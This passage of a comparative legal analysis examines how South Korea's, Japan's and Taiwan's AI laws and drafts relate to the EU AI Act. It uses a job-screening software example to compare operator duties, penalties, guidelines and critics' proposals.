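The screening software falls within a listed field and can seriously affect people's livelihoods, so it is very likely high-impact. This would be less certain if a recruiter made the final decision instead of the software. The lawyer Kang Ji-won, whose talk at the same seminar is covered in ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), said one would then have to work out how much the score influenced the outcome, and the criteria for this are unclear. Under EU law, adding a recruiter would not take the software out of the high-risk class.

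The developer is clearly an operator because it sells the software. It would have to manage the risk of discrimination, prepare explanations of how the software reaches its scores and what data it was trained on, arrange human supervision, and keep records. It would not need to complete a conformity assessment before selling the software. The Act's list of duties has no direct counterpart to the EU rule on representative training data.

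The employer's position is much less clear. Kang gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides loans to its customers, not AI, and so is not an operator. Kang did not endorse this reading and wants the law clarified to rule it out. The employer in the screening example could make the same argument, since it provides no AI to applicants. If that argument succeeded, the developer would have to give advance notice to the employer, as its user, but nobody would have to tell the applicants.

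Kang's concern and the business federation's request are compatible. The law could exempt ordinary internal tools, such as a program that summarises meetings, while stating that anyone who uses high-impact AI on other people is an operator.

Korea's data protection law covers part of the gap. Since March 2024, it has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, and refuse such a decision if it significantly affects them, unless an exception such as consent applies. Employers must also publish the criteria they use for these decisions. These rights could help the rejected applicant more than the Korean Act does, but they apply only to fully automated decisions, so an employer could avoid them by having a recruiter genuinely review each rejection.

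### Japan's headquarters, plan and duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June, and the provisions on the new headquarters and the national plan took effect on 1 September. The Japanese Cabinet Office's one-page summary, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, misprints the year of passage as Reiwa 6 (2024).

Japan's Act has no high-risk or high-impact class. Its central institution is the AI Strategy Headquarters, which is chaired by the prime minister and includes every cabinet minister. The Headquarters prepares the AI Basic Plan, which sets out what the government will do to promote AI research and use. It can also ask other public bodies to cooperate. Taiwan's strategy committee under the premier has a similar coordinating role.

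The Act gives responsibilities to national and local government, research institutions, businesses and the public. Outside government, the strongest wording applies to businesses, which "must" cooperate with national and local government measures. But the Act does not define cooperation, so a company's obligations depend on what the government asks of it. A company could satisfy this duty by answering an official's questions about its product, even if the product was poor.

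The state also collects information about AI, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and considers countermeasures. It can then give businesses guidance, advice and information, but the Act does not let it fine them or order them to withdraw a product. A company might still follow the advice to protect its reputation, or because the ministry giving it also enforces other laws in its field. The Act's review clause lets the government propose changes if they prove necessary, so companies that ignore advice make stricter rules more likely.

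### Why Japan chose a law without penalties

The Cabinet Office says Japan made the law because it lags in developing and using AI and because many people are anxious about the technology. As evidence of the lag, the government cited low private investment and low use. The communications ministry's 2024 white paper had found that about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. As evidence of the anxiety, the government's summary of the bill cited a survey in which 77% of respondents thought AI needed regulation and 13% thought existing rules were enough to make it safe.

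These survey figures only partly support the law's approach. They suggest that people are worried about AI, which may slow its adoption. But most respondents wanted regulation, and the Act provides a plan, guidelines and a power to investigate. It leaves binding rules mainly to existing laws, which only 13% of respondents thought sufficient.

The government responds that the criminal code and sector laws already cover many harms, and that the new Act supplements them. For instance, fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and medical software needs approval under medical device law. This approach avoids duplicate rules and lets ministries act where they have expertise. It works less well when an AI product causes a kind of harm that older laws don't cover. The investigation power is meant to reveal such gaps, but closing them would require new legislation.

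### What the plan and guidelines add

Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. Its four main aims are to use AI more widely, develop it in Japan, make it more trustworthy, and adapt work and society to it. It also sets a long-term goal of having 80% of the public use AI. The plan directs the government's own work and creates no new duties for companies.

In the same month, the Headquarters adopted guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, which the Act requires to follow international norms. Under the guidelines, everyone involved, including developers, businesses that use AI and public bodies, should respect principles such as fairness, safety, transparency and accountability, and take more care where the risks are greater. Companies already had more detailed advice in the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024.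 Both sets of guidelines are voluntary, but a court might treat them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Korea's guidelines mostly interpret companies' existing legal duties, so vague wording leaves companies unsure whether they are breaking the law. In Japan, a company that misreads the guidelines faces no fine under the AI Promotion Act. Companies there are freer to experiment as a result, but applicants have less legal protection.

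### The job-screening example in Japan

Under the Japanese Act, neither the developer nor the employer has to classify the screening software, test it for bias, tell applicants about it or explain a rejection. Both should follow the guidelines and must cooperate if the government investigates. If many applicants complained, officials could study the software and advise the companies to change it. The Act gives individual applicants no claim against either company.

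In Japan, older laws set the binding limits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act forbids sex discrimination in recruitment, so an employer could not lawfully use software that marks women down for being women. But software trained on past hiring records is more likely to penalise things that are more common among women, such as a career break. The ban on indirect sex discrimination covers only three practices listed by the labour ministry, such as requiring, without good reason, a certain height or a willingness to relocate, so a low score for a career break may fall outside it. The ministry enforces the law mainly through advice and recommendations, and can publish the name of an employer that ignores them.

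Japan's Employment Security Act limits the personal information that recruiters may collect about applicants, and data protection law restricts how companies share it. Regulators applied both in 2019, after the recruitment company Recruit Career sold employers scores predicting which students would turn down a job offer. The data protection commission found that the company had not obtained proper consent from thousands of students, and the labour authorities also intervened. Recruit Career withdrew the service. Both regulators addressed consent and data handling, but neither ruled on whether the scores were accurate or fair to the students.

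## How Taiwanese drafters and critics used the foreign laws

Taiwanese drafters and critics cited the EU's AI Act far more than South Korea's or Japan's law, partly because of timing. The European Commission proposed its law in April 2021, but South Korea and Japan passed theirs only after the Taiwanese government had published its first draft. Drafters borrowed the EU's idea of regulating AI by risk, and critics pointed to the duties and bans in the EU law that the drafters had left out.

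### What the drafters borrowed

In September 2023, Chang Li-ching (張麗卿) and colleagues published a full draft act, *人工智慧基本法草案*, in the *Taiwan Law Review* (月旦法學雜誌). In the introduction, they list policies and laws from the United States, the EU, Germany, Japan, South Korea and China, and argue that Taiwan should not fall behind. The Korean entry is an older law on "intelligent informatization" and the Japanese one is a set of guidelines, because neither country had an AI statute yet.

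The EU's bill had more influence on the content. In their notes on risk assessment, the drafters advise the government to consult a 2021 version of the bill, which banned the most dangerous uses and supervised others according to risk. They also cite an American bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022. They left out the EU's bans but proposed duties for companies. A company would have had to publish technical documents before launch, submit a safety monitoring plan if its AI posed risks, and report serious incidents at once. For high-risk AI, a ministry would have needed to approve the plan first. That is stricter than EU law for products such as hiring software, which EU developers assess themselves. However, the draft contained no fines.

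Lin Ching-fu (林勤富, 2025) writes in *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限* that political parties also used the EU's law. The Taiwan People's Party drew on it in bills of 2022 and 2023, both of which set penalties for breaking some of their articles. The Kuomintang (KMT), another opposition party, drew on it in a bill of April 2024 but left the details to ministries. The KMT probably worked from the 2023 draft, because the subjects and article numbers Lin lists for its bill match those of that draft.

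When the NSTC published the government's draft in July 2024, it said it had consulted the American approach of encouraging innovation and the EU's approach of protecting people's rights. By Lin's account, the statement mentioned neither South Korea nor Japan. Lin objects that it was too general to show which approach Taiwan would follow. American policy also changed soon afterwards. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required leading developers to share safety test results with the government.

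The cabinet's 2025 bill kept some of the EU's vocabulary. Chang Chung-hsin quotes its explanatory note on accountability, under which developers, deployers and end users should each bear appropriate responsibility. Taiwan's final Act doesn't define any of these roles, whereas the EU defines its equivalents and attaches duties to them. Chang also writes that MODA set up a centre for testing AI products, meant to help ministries identify high-risk uses. For its methods, MODA drew on international ISO standards, an American risk management framework and the EU's work on trustworthy AI. These were easier to borrow from than the EU's statute because they offer ways to test a product without specifying who must test it.

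### An official's advice to start with guidance

Wang Kai-ping (王凱平, 2025), an NSTC section chief, made the clearest official argument for moving gradually. Wang's report, *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程*, covers a trip to AI conferences in Amsterdam in October 2025, after the cabinet had approved its bill. Wang recommended that ministries follow the EU and others by offering guidance, tools and publicity before imposing binding rules, so that companies could comply without a large rise in costs. The report does not discuss South Korea's AI law and mentions Japan only for its language models.

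The EU is a poor example of guidance coming before hard rules. Wang's own timetable shows that the EU's first bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and that the Commission published its guidelines on them two days later. The EU's guidance explains duties that legislators had already enacted, and companies read it because they face fines. Wang saw this at the conferences, where firms were selling software to help companies comply with the EU Act. Taiwan's guidance would have to work without the threat of fines until ministries wrote binding rules.

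Wang also overstates the EU's requirements by saying that AI systems for personnel decisions need a compliance check by a third party. Developers may check these systems themselves. Wang mentions a proposal in the European Parliament that workers should be able to appeal when AI helps decide on hiring, promotion or dismissal, but does not recommend such a right for Taiwan.

### The case for a light law

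As described earlier, Chang Chung-hsin groups Taiwan with the United States and Japan under soft law, and South Korea with the EU under hard law. Mok and Chu (2026), in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, use almost the same grouping to praise Taiwan's law. They argue that Taiwan has sent developers a clear message of "innovation first". They also argue that the absence of penalties lowers compliance costs and leaves room for more precise rules later, while a risk framework based on international standards keeps Taiwan aligned with other countries.

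Their main evidence for "innovation first" is the priority clause in Article 11, but they leave out its condition that the result must satisfy the Act's principles. A company relying on their summary might expect more protection against older laws than the article gives.

Mok and Chu also suggest that other Asian countries could follow Taiwan, "beginning with Japan". They say Japan has not yet legislated, but it passed its AI Promotion Act about seven months before Taiwan passed the AI Basic Act. This error weakens their argument that Taiwan offers Japan a model, because Japan had already chosen a law without penalties. They are more critical of Taiwan's Act on digital rights, and find it unclear how its ideals will be fulfilled or what part civil society will play.

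In *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨？*, the legal scholar Kuo Jung-chin (郭戎晉, 2025) is more cautious and doubts that one comprehensive law is a good way to govern AI. Such a law may fit the actual risks badly and have unexpected side effects. It may also run into the Collingridge dilemma: regulators know too little about a new technology to control it well, but by the time they understand it, it is hard to change. Kuo points out that countries disagree on how to rank the risks. The EU has four levels, a Brazilian bill had three, and a Canadian one separated "high-impact" systems from all others.

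The dilemma is a stronger reason for Taiwan to keep its rules easy to amend than to delay making them. If employers build their recruitment around a scoring system before anyone tests it for bias, changing it later will cost more. Kuo also considers the EU's law easier to enforce than soft law, which critics have long faulted for having little effect.

### What critics wanted from the EU's law

The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal advocacy group, responded to the NSTC's 2024 draft with a detailed submission. It supported having a law but compared this one to a train that could only accelerate. The draft directed ministries to promote AI and provided for subsidies and tax breaks, but it did not specify who would control the risks or when. The Foundation cited no Korean or Japanese law.

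Its main criticism was that the NSTC had borrowed the idea of risk classification from Europe without attaching any consequences to the classes. Under the draft, ministries "may" follow MODA's framework and set standards for their own fields, so a ministry could do nothing. If a ministry did label a use as risky, the draft specified no consequences. The EU law sets out the duties of developers whose products it classifies as high-risk.

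The Foundation also wanted a list of banned uses, adapted from the EU's. It said the EU completely prohibits uses such as facial recognition and individual predictive policing, but the EU bans only some forms of each. The error does not undermine the proposal, since Taiwan could have adopted the narrower bans.

Another comparison was of the number of defined terms. The EU's Act defines 68, including "risk", while the Taiwanese draft defined only "artificial intelligence". The difference in number means little by itself, because a law that puts detailed duties on companies needs more definitions than one that instructs ministries. Missing definitions matter more where the law assigns responsibility. For example, the draft exempted research and development from liability rules without saying where research ended, so a company could have claimed that a product in use was still being tested.

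Some of the Foundation's best comparisons were with Taiwan's own laws. Taiwan's basic acts on education and indigenous peoples give people rights, such as students' right to learn, and those on communications and the ocean set two-year deadlines for reviewing other laws. These examples rebut the defence that a basic act can only state principles. However, the Foundation doubted that a basic act could authorise ministries to issue binding regulations, which it thought needed more specific laws.

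### How the final Act compares with the 2024 draft

The final Act meets several of the Foundation's objections:

| Objection to the 2024 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|
| No competent authority | The NSTC is the central authority |
| No deadline for new rules | Two years, until January 2028 |
| Ministries "may" set risk rules | Ministries "shall" set them, as needed |
| No clear end to the research exemption | It ends with real-world testing or a product or service |
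| No list of banned uses | Still none |
| No individual rights | Still none that a person can claim under the Act |
| Only "artificial intelligence" defined | Unchanged |

The changes make it easier to hold ministries to account but do little for people harmed by AI. A rejected job applicant, for example, can now identify which authority is responsible for the Act and when rules are due, but gains no new rights.

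There is no evidence that the Foundation's submission caused the changes. According to Chang Chung-hsin, legislators insisted on naming an authority. The 2023 draft had already named MODA as the authority and given ministries three years to revise their rules. By Wang's account, the cabinet's bill already required ministries to make rules, so that change came before parliament's final vote.

One change moved the Act away from the EU's approach. The 2024 draft had ministries write "risk grading standards", in the Foundation's translation, and Wang quotes the cabinet's bill as calling for tiered (層級) rules based on risk. Article 16 of the final Act drops the word "tiered". Ministries can still write stricter rules for more dangerous uses, but the Act no longer requires them to arrange their rules in levels.

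### Critics who wanted a mixture of soft and hard law

Lin proposes mixing soft and hard law rather than copying the EU's Act, and considers the division between the two too simple. Regulators would learn from voluntary standards and codes which problems need binding rules, while legislators would immediately address the uses that most threaten basic rights. For example, they could ban police from using live facial recognition in public places or require a permit for it. Public bodies would register the AI they use, and developers or users of AI would assess its effect on people's rights.

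To show the need, Lin points to AI that Taiwanese authorities introduced without specific legal authority. The police used a facial recognition tool called M-Police, and the judiciary launched a system that shows judges sentencing trends in similar cases. Lin thinks EU law might ban such systems or class them as high-risk. The ban on live identification would apply to M-Police only if officers used it to identify people live, so the high-risk class seems more likely. Either way, EU law would have required a legal decision that Taiwan had not made.

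Lin also uses a European case to argue that data protection law cannot replace AI law. In 2023, a Dutch court ordered the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola to explain automated decisions to drivers who said algorithms had cut off their work. In Lin's view, data protection law let the drivers ask how the system worked but not challenge the companies' use of it.

Before the Act passed, Lin warned that a basic act could ease public pressure and so weaken the political drive for the sector laws Taiwan needed most. The lack of sector rules so far fits this warning but does not yet confirm it, because the ministries' deadline has not passed.

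In *醫療領域人工智慧之規範模式選擇* (2026), the High Court judge Liao Chien-yu (廖建瑜) applies foreign laws to a single field, medicine. Liao welcomes the flexibility of Taiwan's Act and the time it gives small companies to adapt. But the Act does not say which medical AI is high-risk, or whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor is responsible.

Liao proposes building on Taiwan's rules for medical devices. A health chatbot would face light rules, a tool that helps doctors read scans would need testing and registration, and a system that makes diagnoses itself would need official approval based on clinical evidence. Liao takes the idea of a public register of high-risk systems from the EU, and proposes that Taiwanese law, like Italian law, leave medical decisions to doctors. Liao also reads Article 17 as a possible basis for compensating patients without proof of fault, as Taiwan already does for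 some injuries from medicines. These proposals are practical because health officials already approve medical devices, whereas hiring software has no comparable approval system.

The legislator Fan Yun (范雲) and colleagues cited the EU on copyright in their bill's explanatory note, which Chang Chung-hsin quotes. They wrote that news organisations and publishers had complained that AI developers used their work without fair payment, and that the EU's AI Act therefore requires companies to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. This requirement is a good precedent for a duty to respect copyright, but a weaker one for a duty to pay. Wang's report explains that EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, including commercial AI development, unless the owner opts out. Chang notes that applying this exception to AI development is disputed, and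 that a German court found that OpenAI needed permission to train on song lyrics and music managed by the rights society GEMA. Taiwan's final Act directs the government to protect intellectual property when improving AI data, but puts no copyright duty on developers.

### Does South Korea belong with the EU?

Chang Chung-hsin's test puts South Korea in the same group as the EU because its law sets penalties. But companies risk much smaller fines in South Korea. The EU's maximum fine for breaching high-risk duties is several hundred times South Korea's, and South Korea is not collecting fines yet. Liao describes the Korean approach as "develop first, regulate later" and says the law does not centre on punishment or compulsory measures.

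The grouping works better for Mok and Chu's argument about costs. A company spends money on keeping records, explaining results and arranging human supervision even if the fine for not doing so is small. South Korea requires all three for high-impact AI, while Taiwan's Act does not yet require any of them. Taiwan is therefore cheaper for developers today, though this could change when ministries write their rules.

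### Is Taiwan's Act like Japan's?

The comparison with Japan is accurate about penalties, since neither law sets any. But Taiwan's Act, unlike Japan's, requires ministries to write risk-based rules by a deadline and attaches consequences to a high-risk label.

Japan's law is stricter on companies in one respect, because it places a general duty on them to cooperate with government measures, which Taiwan's Act does not. The two laws could be much more alike in practice if Taiwanese ministries decide that their fields need no new rules, as the words "as needed" allow.

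### Does the EU's delay support the drafters?

The EU decided to postpone its high-risk duties in 2026, too late for the drafters to cite. Wang still expected these duties to begin in August 2026. The delay supports Wang's advice to prepare companies first, because the EU's own preparations were late and Taiwan would have faced the same problem if it had copied the EU's timetable.

The EU's delay gives less support to leaving high-risk duties out of Taiwan's law. The EU kept almost all of these duties and set new dates for them, so companies know what the law will require and can prepare. For hiring software, the new date falls about six weeks before Taiwan's deadline. A developer selling in both places can already plan for the EU's requirements, but it must wait for Taiwan's Ministry of Labour to decide whether Taiwan will have any.
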